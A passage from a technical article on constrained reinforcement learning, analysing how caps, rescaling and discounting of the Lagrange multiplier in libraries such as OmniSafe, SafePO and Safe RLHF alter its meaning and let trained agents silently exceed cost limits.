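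The scaled sigmoid caps λ because its output lies between 0 and B. Its slope with respect to u is λ(1 − λ/B), which is largest at λ = B/2 and shrinks towards zero near the cap. With B = 5, the slope is 1.25 at λ = 2.5 but about 0.05 at λ = 4.95. Plain gradient descent applies the slope twice, once to convert the gradient in λ into a step in u and once to convert that step back into a change in λ. At 4.95, λ therefore moves about 1/400 as fast as a multiplier stored directly. If the warehouse robot is 10 under its limit and the learning rate is 0.01, a clamped multiplier falls by 0.1 on the next update and the sigmoid one by about 0.00025.

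Adam partly offsets the sigmoid's small gradients near the cap by rescaling them. But its running average of squared gradients spans about a thousand updates by default, longer than many training runs, so earlier large gradients from the middle of the sigmoid still shrink the steps near the cap. A scaled sigmoid avoids the sharp corner of a clamp, but it keeps the multiplier high long after the constraint cost has fallen.

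### Dividing by 1 + λ

OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code divides the combined advantage, A_R − λA_C, by 1 + λ, as does the example in SafePO's documentation. The result is a weighted average of A_R and −A_C, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), so its absolute value never exceeds the larger of |A_R| and |A_C|. The division does not change λ itself.

The next table gives the effect for an action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1.

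| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Combined advantage, undivided | Combined advantage, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | −97 | −0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.9990 | −997 | −0.996 |

Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the divided advantage, but it raises the weight on cost from 100 to 1,000 times the weight on reward. An action with a reward advantage of 200 and a cost advantage of 1 has a divided advantage of 0.99 at λ = 100, so PPO encourages it, and −0.80 at λ = 1,000, so PPO discourages it. With or without the division, PPO encourages an action exactly when A_R exceeds λA_C.

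Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the cost term small but also shrinks the reward term. In a part of the warehouse without hazards, the cost advantage is zero and the combined advantage is A_R/(1 + λ). The reward signal falls to about 1% of its usual size at λ = 100 and about 0.1% at λ = 1,000. Whether this slows learning depends on the optimiser. Policy networks usually train with Adam too, which cancels a constant factor common to all gradients. The division therefore matters most while λ is changing quickly or when the loss contains other terms. Libraries may also rescale the advantages before applying λ, which changes the effect of a given λ. FSRL, for example, can standardise each advantage within a batch.

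Other terms do matter in language-model training. *Safe RLHF* applies the same division to its losses, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text. Both track cost with a moving average of the cost model's outputs. *Safe RLHF* also penalises drift from a reference model and, because of the division, splits this penalty evenly between the reward and the cost. Suppose each half has weight β/2 and pushes against drift. The half in the reward is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ) and the half in the cost by λ/(1 + λ), so their total weight is β/2 whatever λ is. If the whole penalty were in the reward, it would shrink as λ rose, and drift would be penalised least when the model was over its cost limit.

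The PKU-Alignment script caps λ at 5, so the weight on cost is at most 5/6 and the weight on reward is at least 1/6. Without the cap, dividing by 1 + λ would let the weight on reward approach zero as λ grows.

### The cap in the learning rate

A multiplier with no stated maximum may still have one in practice. Adam's step is the learning rate times the ratio of the gradients' running average to the square root of the running average of their squares. When the excess cost is constant, this ratio is 1, so λ rises by the learning rate at each update.

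The configuration that GoodEureka posted has a learning rate of 0.035 and 10 million steps in batches of 20,000. OmniSafe's benchmark uses the same batch size and training length. That makes 500 updates, so a λ that starts near zero and rises at every update ends at about

500 × 0.035 = 17.5.

λ could climb further only if the excess cost grew during training, since Adam's steps can then be longer than the learning rate. Even reaching 10 takes 286 updates, or 5.7 million steps over the limit. Plain gradient ascent has no such ceiling. With the same learning rate and a constant excess of 25, it would bring λ to about 437.

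The ceiling is usually lower than 17.5, because the excess tends to shrink as the policy improves. Suppose the cost is 40 over the limit for 100 updates and 4 over for the next 100. Adam's running average of squared gradients still includes the large early ones, so by the 200th update λ is rising by only about 0.005 per update. A small violation late in training therefore adds little to the weight on cost, even if it persists.

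Training length also changes the ceiling. OmniSafe's recipe for a shorter benchmark of about 1 million steps cuts the batch to 2,048 steps, which preserves the 500 updates. Keeping batches of 20,000 steps in the shorter run would leave 50 updates and a ceiling of 1.75. That is too low for the warehouse robot, whose λ* is 2, even though no setting called a cap would be responsible. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, and the four-legged one trained for 100 million in batches of 60,000. With one Adam update per batch at a learning rate of 0.035, the ceilings would be about 12 and 58.

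None of these figures is derived from the slack. With rewards scaled into [0,1], the theoretical interval worked out earlier for Safety Gym must extend to at least 80. An Adam multiplier with SafePO's example settings cannot reach 80 in 500 updates under a constant violation. This does no harm on tasks where λ* is small. But λ is still limited when the cap is left at None, and changing the learning rate to stabilise training also changes how high λ can go.

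How large λ grows also depends on the form in which the program stores it. Starting from λ = 1, 500 upward steps of 0.035 in the stored parameter bring λ to 18.5 if it is stored directly, about 18 with a softplus, and about 40 million with an exponential. OmniSafe's tutorial notes that users often struggle to find a hyperparameter that balances reward against constraints.

### Defaults and stated reasons

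| Library or paper | Device | Default or setting | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniSafe, shared multiplier class | Clamp after the optimiser step | None, meaning no cap | None given |
| OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian | Division by 1 + λ | Always on | None given in the code |
| SafePO, documentation example | Adam update, division by 1 + λ | Initial λ 0.001, learning rate 0.035, no cap passed | Adam gives a smooth update |
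| SafePO, CUP | Upper bound on λ | 0.2, as reported by GoodEureka | None in the report |
| *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* | Projection onto [0, ν_max] | ν_max, chosen by the user | Keeps ν from becoming too large |
| PKU-Alignment, Safe RLHF launch script | Maximum on λ | 5.0 | None given |
| *Safe RLHF* | Division by 1 + λ | Always on | Normalises the two losses |
| *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* | Adam step, projection onto [0, ∞) | No cap | Projection keeps λ non-negative |
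| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fixed weight on cost above the limit | A moderate constant | Sufficient for high safety in ablations |

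## Why the multiplier in code is not the multiplier in the theorem

λ* and the slack bound are measured in return per unit of cost, but a cap of 2 or 5 is written in a configuration file without units. Comparing the cap with the bound requires knowing how the code scales return and cost before it applies the multiplier, and most implementations rescale at least one of them.

### Return per unit of cost

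In the three-action example at d = 3, λ* is 1 and the safe action gives a slack bound of 7/3. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but λ* rises to 10 and the slack bound to 70/3. A cap of 2 is twice λ* before the rescaling and a fifth of it afterward.

Changing the cost scale has the opposite effect. Multiplying the original costs and the limit by 10 lowers λ* to 0.1, so the same cap is twenty times λ*. The task is the same in all three versions, so a cap copied from one project to another keeps its meaning only if the reward and cost scales are copied with it.

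### Standardised advantages

PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy with the combined advantage A_R − λA_C. Many implementations first standardise advantages within each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the average policy gradient unchanged because it shifts every action's advantage by the same amount, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and cost.

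Suppose the code divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation σ_R and only centres the cost advantages. Leaving out the means, the combined advantage becomes

A_R/σ_R − λA_C = (1/σ_R)(A_R − λσ_R A_C).

The factor 1/σ_R rescales the whole update, much as division by 1 + λ does. Inside the bracket, cost has weight λσ_R relative to reward. This weight is the theorem's multiplier, so a cap of B in the code acts as a cap of Bσ_R in the theorem's units.

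If the code also divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ_C, the same step gives

A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C = (1/σ_R)(A_R − λ(σ_R/σ_C)A_C),

and the cap acts as Bσ_R/σ_C. Code that standardises only the combined advantage divides both terms by the same number, which leaves the cap at B.

Standardising the reward advantages solves the reward-scale problem. Multiplying rewards by 10 multiplies σ_R by 10, so the effective cap rises by the same factor as λ*. But σ_R also depends on the policy, so the effective cap changes during training. The table shows this for a cap of 2 in the three-action example, where λ* = 1 at d = 3.

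| Policy | σ_R | σ_C | Effective cap, reward standardised | Effective cap, both standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three actions equally often | 4.11 | 2.49 | 8.22 | 3.30 |
| Moderate 75%, fast 25% | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 2 |
| Moderate 5%, fast 95% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Moderate 1%, fast 99% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 |

In the last row, the policy's cost is 5.96, almost twice the limit, and standardising only the reward has lowered the effective cap below λ*. Even with λ at its cap, the update makes the fast action more likely. With unstandardised advantages, a multiplier of 2 would push the policy back towards the moderate action. The effective cap is lowest when the policy has nearly settled on one action. When training a neural network, exploration noise and errors in the advantage estimates usually keep σ_R well above zero, so the effective cap should fall less.

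Standardisation also changes how large the multiplier in code needs to be. At λ*, every action the optimal policy takes has a combined advantage of zero, because otherwise shifting probability between actions would raise the Lagrangian. So A_R = λ*A_C for these actions, and σ_R = λ*σ_C. When both advantages are standardised, the code multiplier that balances reward against cost at the optimal policy is λ*σ_C/σ_R = 1 for any task, provided the policy mixes actions of different cost. This may be part of the reason small caps work as often as they do.

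If only the reward advantages are standardised, the balancing value is λ*/σ_R, which equals 1/σ_C. At d = 3 it is 0.58. If the limit rose to 5.9, the best policy would take the fast action 97.5% of the time and the code multiplier would have to reach 1.6, although λ* would still be 1. These values assume exact advantages and an exactly optimal policy, so they are only a guide for real training.

A changing σ_R also breaks the convergence argument. Write σ_k for the conversion factor at iteration k. The policy now responds to λ_kσ_k, so its near-optimality condition becomes

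J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k) + λ_kσ_k c_k ≤ ε_k.

The dual update still contributes terms in λ_k alone, which no longer cancel with the terms in the condition. Dividing the condition by σ_k restores the cancellation but weights each iteration's lost return by 1/σ_k, while the violations keep equal weights. If σ_k is constant at σ, the violation lemma still holds, with Bσ in place of B. If σ_k varies, the average return and the average violation come from different mixtures of the K policies, and the lemma applies to neither.

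### What OmniSafe and SafePO do

OmniSafe has separate switches for reward and cost advantages. The reward switch centres the reward advantages and divides them by σ_R, but the cost switch only centres the cost advantages. The documentation describes "the same trick" for both, which would suggest an effective cap of Bσ_R/σ_C. In the code, the effective cap is Bσ_R when the reward switch is on and B when it is off, whether or not the cost switch is on.

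Both switches default to off in OmniSafe's basic buffer class, but the training code overrides them with the values in the algorithm's configuration. Anyone interpreting a cap therefore has to look up the reward switch as well. The training log doesn't help much, because OmniSafe computes σ_R for every batch but records only the mean reward advantage, which standardisation sets to about zero.

OmniSafe also has separate settings for normalising the rewards and costs themselves, which can change the effective cap again. When cost normalisation is on, the policy update uses the normalised costs, but the dual update still uses the original ones, as comments in OmniSafe's rollout code explain. If the normaliser divides each cost by s, the cost advantages are also divided by s, and the effective cap becomes B/s, or Bσ_R/s if the reward advantages are standardised. Dividing the rewards by a constant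 changes the effective cap only if the reward advantages are not standardised, because standardisation cancels the constant.

The example in SafePO's documentation combines advantages that are already in its data buffer, so any earlier standardisation changes the units of λ there too. The example normalises observations but not rewards or costs. According to the documentation, normalising rewards doesn't consistently help, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d speed-limit tasks. A user who follows this advice and normalises rewards on only some tasks may also change what the same cap means from one task to another.

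### Rescaling by gradient norms

Stooke and colleagues wanted a multiplier that is insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. Their method multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths,

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

so that the policy moves along ∇J_R − λβ∇J_C, up to a common factor. The effective cap is Bβ. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies β by 10, and the code multiplier can stay where it was.

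At a policy where the reward and cost gradients balance, ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C, so β = λ* and the code multiplier that balances them is again 1. That value assumes exact gradients. Noise in a finite batch tends to lengthen both gradient estimates, so the ratio of their lengths may not be close to λ*.

The curves of return against cost that Spoor and colleagues plotted suggest a way to measure the conversion, because the slope of such a curve is the multiplier in the theorem's units. Training with a fixed code multiplier reaches one point on the curve, and the slope there divided by that multiplier estimates the conversion factor. However, the curve for one task takes 250 training runs (25 multipliers with 10 seeds each), and the slope at any point depends on noisy neighbouring points.

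### Discounted advantages and undiscounted costs

The dual update and the policy update may also use different measures of cost. In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, the dual update compares the limit with the undiscounted total cost of an episode, while the policy update uses cost advantages computed from discounted sums. The settings list a separate discount factor for cost, but the on-policy training code passes only the reward's discount factor to the buffer, which uses it for both. SafePO's documentation likewise combines total episode costs with a discount factor of 0.99.

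If reward and cost both arrive evenly over an episode, discounting shrinks them by the same proportion and λ* hardly changes. It can change much more when one arrives later than the other. Suppose an action earns 1 unit of reward immediately and causes 1 unit of cost 100 steps later. Without discounting, reward and cost balance at λ = 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later cost counts for only 0.37, so the multiplier must reach about 2.7 before the policy update discourages the action. A cap of 2 would be too low, even though it is twice the undiscounted value. If the cost came first and the reward later, the required multiplier would be less than 1.

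This mismatch does not arise in the theorem, because its Lagrangian and its dual update use the same J_C. In code, even a cap computed from a correct bound on the undiscounted slack may be wrong for the discounted problem that the policy update solves.

OmniSafe also averages the episode cost over a window of 50 episodes. With 1,000-step episodes and 20,000-step batches, each batch contains 20 episodes, so the average includes episodes from two earlier policies. This doesn't affect the units of λ, but it delays the multiplier's response to changes in the policy.

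### Slack bounds for six simulated robots

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* reports enough results to roughly compare a cap with the slack bound. It trains six simulated robots to move under a speed limit. The cost of each step is the robot's speed, and each cost limit is half the cost incurred by an unconstrained PPO agent trained on a million samples.

A motionless robot has zero cost, so its slack equals the cost limit. If its return is at least zero, the slack bound is at most the best safe return divided by the limit. The best safe return is unknown, so the next table uses the return that FOCOPS achieved instead.

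| Robot | Cost limit | FOCOPS return | Return divided by limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 31.94 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,612.2 | 10.6 |
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,830.0 | 17.7 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,953.4 | 23.6 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,485.9 | 30.4 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 4,529.7 | 225 |

FOCOPS used a cap of 2 for all six robots, chosen in a hyperparameter sweep over 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and no cap. The same sweep gave 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2 for a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Taken at face value, the cap of 2 is above the slack bound for Swimmer and less than 1% of the bound for Humanoid. Yet FOCOPS's average cost exceeded the limit by at most about 3% on any of the six robots.

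This isn't a contradiction, because a loose bound can be far above λ*. But the rough figures are also unreliable. The learned return may be below the best safe return, which would make the figures too low. Two other, much larger problems make them too high.

The bonus for staying upright raises some robots' figures. The standard Gym settings give Ant, Hopper and Walker2d 1 per step and Humanoid 5. An Ant that stood still for all 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000, and using that baseline instead of zero cuts its figure from 17.7 to about 8. A Humanoid that could stand still that long would earn about 5,000, more than FOCOPS achieved. The Humanoid's figure of 225 therefore mostly reflects this bonus, which the speed limit doesn't take away.

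The other problem is that the costs in the table are discounted, at 0.99 in the paper's pseudocode, while the returns are not. The HalfCheetah results show this. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a return of 1,612 requires at least 1,612 units of total speed, yet its reported cost is only 152. Discounting at 0.99 reduces an even stream over 1,000 steps about tenfold, which accounts for the difference. Discounting the return too would lower HalfCheetah's ratio of return to cost from 10.6 to about 1.1.

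A better bound follows from the reward formula and needs no learned return. Apart from Humanoid, each robot's reward is forward speed plus any bonus, minus penalties for effort and, for Ant, contact forces. Forward speed can't exceed the speed that counts as cost. A policy within the limit therefore collects at most d from discounted forward speed, beyond the bonus that it would also earn by standing still. Dividing this by the slack of the motionless robot, which is also d, gives

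λ* ≤ d/d = 1.

Humanoid's reward weights forward speed by 1.25, so its bound is 1.25. The argument assumes that the robot can stand still for the whole episode with negligible effort. Ant can do this easily, and Swimmer and HalfCheetah have no bonus, so the argument doesn't require them to stand. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid have to balance, and if they can't do so at low speed, their bounds are higher.

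In consistent units, most of the spread from 1.3 to 225 disappears. If the code applied a cap of 2 to raw advantages, the cap would be twice the slack bound for five of the robots and 1.6 times the bound for Humanoid. The paper instead normalises advantages by their batch mean and standard deviation, without distinguishing reward from cost. The cap therefore acts as 2σ_R if only the reward advantages are normalised, or as 2σ_R/σ_C if the cost advantages are too. If both are normalised, the balancing multiplier near the optimum is about 1, so a cap of 2 leaves some room on every task.

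Walker2d also shows that a discounted cost can understate a robot's speed over a whole episode. Its return includes at most 1,000 in bonuses, so its average forward speed over 1,000 steps must be at least 1.49. The discounted cost of 81 corresponds to a weighted average of about 0.81, because half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps. The robot starts from rest and moves much faster later, when its speed adds little to the discounted cost.

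### Whether published caps match the bound

A cap in code corresponds to the theorem's upper limit under four conditions. First, the cap must be computed from the return and slack of a known safe policy, with a margin such as the customary factor of two. Second, that calculation must use the same discounting and normalisation for return and cost as the policy update. Third, the dual update must use the same cost as the advantages. Fourth, if the code rescales advantages or gradients, the cap must account for the conversion factor, which has to be roughly constant for the proof to apply.

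Converting the cap to the code's units can change it considerably. In the three-action example, twice the safe action's slack bound is 14/3, or about 4.7. If the code standardises only the reward advantages and σ_R can fall to 0.40, the cap in the code must be about 12 to keep the effective cap at or above 4.7. The effective cap still varies with σ_R.

None of the published settings described so far meets all four conditions. OmniSafe's default of None keeps λ* inside the allowed interval but gives no finite limit to compare with the bound. The cap of 0.2 that GoodEureka reported for SafePO's CUP limits a multiplier in a step without a reward term, so the slack bound doesn't apply to it. The PKU-Alignment script turns off the normalisation of rewards and costs, which removes one reason to convert between scales, but it doesn't tie the cap of 5.0 to the slack of a safe model.

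FOCOPS comes closest to matching the theorem. Its pseudocode discounts the measured cost and the advantages at the same rate, and its cap is above the slack bound for these six tasks in raw units. But the cap came from a sweep for performance, and the algorithm applies it to normalised advantages. A different reward formula could raise λ* well above 2. Whether the cap was still high enough would then depend on the standard deviations in each batch, which the paper does not report.

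## What an agent learns when the cap is too low

An agent trained with a cap B below λ* learns to exceed the cost limit wherever doing so gains more than B in return per unit of extra cost. B is the effective cap, in return per unit of cost, so a cap taken from code first needs the conversions in the previous section.

### The capped dual as a hinge penalty

Fix a policy π and let λ vary over [0, B]. The Lagrangian J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) is then a straight line in λ. If π is over the limit, the line falls as λ grows and is lowest at λ = B. If π is under the limit, the line rises and is lowest at λ = 0. If π meets the limit exactly, the line is flat. In every case

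min over λ in [0, B] of L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − B[J_C(π) − d]₊.

The right-hand side, the hinge score of π, is the policy's return minus a hinge penalty of slope B. Without a cap, the minimum would be −∞ for any policy over the limit, which is how the ordinary Lagrangian enforces a hard constraint. The cap makes the penalty finite, equal to B times the policy's excess over the limit.

Maximising both sides over policies gives a max-min problem on the left and the hinge-penalty problem on the right, with no assumptions so far. But the dual update works in the other order. It minimises g(λ), which is already a maximum over policies. The equivalence therefore needs one more step:

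min over λ in [0, B] of max over π of L(π, λ) = max over π of min over λ in [0, B] of L(π, λ).

The left side is never smaller than the right. To show that they are equal, we can describe each policy by its occupancy measure. Return and cost are linear in that measure, which *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses to write a finite CMDP as a linear program. The set of all occupancy measures is convex and the interval [0, B] is bounded, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows us to exchange the minimum and maximum. This works even though the problem is non-concave in the policy itself, as Ding and colleagues note of their own saddle-point problem. Because B is finite, the exchange doesn't need the Slater condition, so the equivalence also covers cost limits that no policy can meet.

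The three-action example confirms this for d = 1 and B = 2. The dual function is the largest of λ, 6 − λ and 10 − 5λ. On [0, 2] it decreases to its minimum of 4 at λ = 2. The hinge scores are 0 for the safe action, 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 for the moderate one and 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 for the fast one, and no mixture scores higher than 4.

### What fails for neural policies

The set of occupancy measures that a neural network of fixed size can produce may not be convex, and in the example it isn't convex if the agent must pick a single action. At d = 3 with B = 1.2, the hinge scores are 0, 6 and 6.4, so an agent trained with the hinge penalty picks the fast action, which has a cost of 6, even though B is above λ* = 1. An algorithm that adjusts λ instead keeps switching between the moderate and fast actions around λ = 1, so the two problems now have different solutions. The agent trained with the hinge penalty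 picks the moderate action only if B exceeds 4/3, which is the return gained per unit of excess cost by switching from the moderate action to the fast one.

A network trained with gradients may also get stuck at a local optimum well below the maximum over all policies that appears on both sides of the exchange.

When the cap is too low, however, the equivalence doesn't depend on convexity. If B is below every minimiser of g, then g is falling at λ = B. The slope of g is d minus the cost of the maximising policy, so every policy that maximises the Lagrangian at B exceeds the limit d. For such a policy, the hinge score equals the Lagrangian at B. No policy's hinge score is above its Lagrangian at B, so a policy that maximises the Lagrangian there also maximises the hinge score.

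The match also holds for individual gradient steps. At any policy over the limit, the gradient of the hinge score is ∇J_R − B∇J_C, the same gradient that a multiplier at its cap produces. A network that gets stuck there gets stuck in the same place whether it is trained on the hinge score or with the capped multiplier.

### Caps above, at and below the optimal multiplier

P(c) is the best return at a cost of up to c, so the best hinge score at a cost c above the limit d is P(c) − B(c − d). In the three-action example, P has slope 3 up to a cost of 2, slope 1 from 2 to 6, and slope 0 after that, because no action earns more than 10.

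If B is above λ*, the inequality P(c) ≤ P(d) + λ*(c − d) implies that a violating policy's hinge score is at most P(d) − (B − λ*)(c − d), which is less than P(d). Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so the maximisers of the hinge score are exactly the constrained optima. Milosevic and colleagues give a short proof of this for general convex problems. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same inequality for an algorithm that picks among ready-made controllers. If λ* isn't unique, B only has to exceed the smallest optimal value. At d = 2, where any value from 1 to 3 is optimal, a cap of 1.5 is enough.

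Raising B further doesn't make the optimal policy more cautious, because a hinge penalty, unlike a fixed weight on all cost, lets the agent use its whole cost allowance.

If B equals λ*, feasible and infeasible policies can have the same penalized return. At d = 3 with B = 1, the fast action ties with the constrained optimum, as in the example after the violation lemma. So does every mixture of the moderate and fast actions with a cost between 3 and 6. Noise in the advantage estimates then determines which of these policies the agent learns. The tie is exact because the frontier of return against cost is straight just above d = 3. On a curved frontier, the constrained optimum would have the highest penalized return, but exceeding the cost limit slightly would lower that return by almost nothing.

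If the cap B is below λ*, the frontier just above the cost limit is steeper than B, so extra cost adds more return than the penalty takes away. The agent settles at the cost where the frontier's slope has fallen to B or, at a corner, where the slope drops from above B to below it.

| Cost limit d | λ* | Cap B | What the agent learns | Cost | Reward | Hinge score | Best safe reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
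| 3 | 1 | 2 | Moderate 75%, fast 25% | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Moderate and fast, with fast at least 25% | 3 to 6 | 7 to 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Fast | 6 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Safe 50%, moderate 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | Fast | 6 | 10 | 7.5 | 3 |

A cap of 2 is harmless at d = 3, but at d = 1 the agent incurs twice the permitted cost and earns twice the best safe reward. The rewards, costs and cap are the same in both rows, but the stricter limit raises λ* from 1 to 3. So a cap that worked well in a hyperparameter sweep at one cost limit may be too low at a tighter one.

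The dual update reaches this state in twelve steps if d = 1, B = 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent always finds the best action for the current λ. At λ = 0 the agent takes the fast action, which exceeds the limit by 5, so λ rises by 0.5 per update and reaches 1 after two updates. The agent then switches to the moderate action, which exceeds the limit by 1, so λ rises by 0.1 per update and reaches 2 on the twelfth. Every later update computes 2.1, which the clamp reduces to 2. Without the cap, ten more updates would have brought λ to 3, where the safe action becomes competitive.

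Even a cap that is too low limits the excess. The learned policy's hinge score is at least as high as the constrained optimum's, so its excess is at most its extra return over that optimum divided by B. At d = 1 and B = 2, this bound is 3/2 and the actual excess is 1.

The shape of the frontier determines how much of this allowance the agent uses. In the example, a cap of 0.99 at d = 3 makes the cost jump from 3 to 6, because the slope is 1 over that whole range. On a smooth frontier, the overshoot grows gradually as the cap falls. If the best return at cost c were 20√c, then λ* would be 2 at a limit of 25. A cap of 1.9 would lead to a cost of about 28, and a cap of 1 to a cost of 100. In Spoor and colleagues' navigation task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so with a limit of 10, for example, a moderately low cap would probably let the cost rise to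 around 20 and not much further.

### Why saturation goes unnoticed

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2018 paper on the uncapped method, describes λ as rising on a slow timescale until the policy satisfies the constraint. A capped λ also stops rising when it saturates, and the flat curve in the training log does not show whether the cost came down or the clamp stopped the increase. A reader who expects the uncapped behavior will take the flat curve as a sign of success.

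The problem is no easier to see in the other curves. The policy stops changing because the agent is maximising a fixed objective. Its return is higher than any safe policy could earn: 6 instead of 3 at d = 1, and 10 instead of 7 at d = 3 with a cap of 0.5. The hinge score is also higher in the first case, at 4 instead of 3. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) proves more generally that when the best policy under a penalty violates the constraint, its penalised score is at least as high as the constrained optimum. A hyperparameter search that ranks runs by return or by the penalised objective will therefore tend to favour runs in which the cap was too low.

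The program raises no error, because clamping a number is ordinary arithmetic. The dual update still computes a positive step after every batch, and the clamp discards it. A reader can detect the problem only by comparing the measured cost curve with the limit. Even then, on a noisy task or early in a long run, a cost above the limit can look like training that needs more time.

Neither longer training nor a stricter cost limit helps. When λ is held at B, the limit d enters the Lagrangian only through the constant Bd and doesn't appear in the combined advantage A_R − BA_C, so changing d has no effect on the policy.

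Suppose a designer trains at d = 1 with a cap of 2, sees a cost of 2, and responds by tightening the limit.

| Cost limit d | λ | Action | Cost | Reward | Excess over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | 6 | 1.9 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, and only the reported excess changes. A stricter limit makes the dual steps larger, so λ reaches its cap sooner, but the agent learns the same behavior. Loosening the limit doesn't change that behavior either, until d exceeds 2 and the moderate action is within the limit.

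This matters because tightening the limit is a normal way to add a safety margin. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) suggest it in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and remembers only a fixed number of recent observations. The short memory can distort a policy's estimated cost, so they suggest lowering the training limit by the largest possible distortion. In their analysis, the guaranteed slack shrinks by twice that amount, once because the limit is stricter and once because the safe policy's own cost is uncertain. If the distortion is a quarter of the original slack, the guaranteed slack halves and their upper bound on λ*, which is 2/((1−γ)ξ), doubles. Their bound accounts for the reduced slack, but a designer who tightens the limit and keeps a hand-picked cap may saturate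 the multiplier and lose the safety margin.

Pandit and colleagues' algorithm treats saturation as a separate case. In each round it searches [0, Λ] for the smallest weight on cost that brings the estimated cost down to the budget, instead of accumulating a multiplier over time. It first checks whether a weight of zero is enough and whether even Λ is too small, so an implementer could log each time Λ is too small. They set Λ from the slack of a safe policy, at twice the crude bound on λ*, which leaves the margin the violation lemma needs.

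### Exact penalty methods

Some algorithms use a hinge penalty on purpose. They replace the dual update with a fixed slope, usually written κ, and their papers state how large κ must be. Optimisation textbooks call such a penalty exact because a finite slope is enough to give the solution of the constrained problem.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) propose P3O, the algorithm most similar to PPO-Lagrangian, in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In each update, P3O uses the cost advantages to predict the new policy's cost. While the prediction is within the limit, P3O runs ordinary PPO on reward. Once the prediction exceeds the limit, it adds the cost term with weight κ. Apart from clipping and rescaling, this penalized update is the same as PPO-Lagrangian's with a multiplier saturated at B = κ. However, P3O removes the weight as soon as the predicted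 cost is back under the limit, even partway through an update, while PPO-Lagrangian needs a series of dual updates to bring a saturated multiplier down.

A finite slope can enforce the limit because the hinge has a kink there. A squared penalty, B times the square of the excess v, has almost no slope near the limit, so a small violation always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. At d = 1 in the three-action example, where λ* = 3, the best policy under a squared penalty exceeds the limit by λ*/(2B), or 0.05 at B = 30. The excess shrinks as B grows but never reaches zero.

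The penalised and constrained problems are guaranteed to have the same solutions only when κ is strictly larger than the largest optimal multiplier. Zhang and colleagues also allow κ to equal it, but at d = 3 with κ = 1, the fast action ties with the constrained optimum, so the penalised problem has solutions that violate the limit. Their proof supposes that a violating policy is optimal and derives that the constrained optimum does at least as well. They call this a contradiction, but both statements are true when the two policies tie. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization* and *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), a paper on general optimisation, both state the strict condition, while *CSPO* (2026) repeats the weaker version from P3O. Milosevic and colleagues give one version in their main text and the other in their appendix.

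The tie matters little because nobody is likely to hit λ* exactly, but the assumption about the policy class is more serious. The P3O proof requires the constrained optimum to also maximise the Lagrangian, and derives this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For a neural network, those conditions guarantee only a stationary point, which need not be a maximum. For example, the single-action agent described earlier still chose the fast action at a slope of 1.2, which was above λ*.

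*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a library for simulated driving, states the same theorem without assuming convexity. It applies the theorem to Exact Penalty Optimization, whose policy is deterministic and therefore can't randomise between actions. A slope above λ* doesn't guarantee that this method works. It may still work, because small changes in a continuous action such as steering can produce a smooth frontier.

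Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that κ has to exceed an unknown multiplier, and they also show why it can't be set arbitrarily high. P3O estimates the effect of an update from states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. One version of their algorithm therefore raises κ step by step up to a maximum, κ_max, which acts as a cap and has to satisfy the same condition. The other version normalises the advantages and keeps κ fixed, which they report works well across tasks. That fits the earlier calculation that the balancing multiplier is about 1 when the code standardises both reward and cost advantages.

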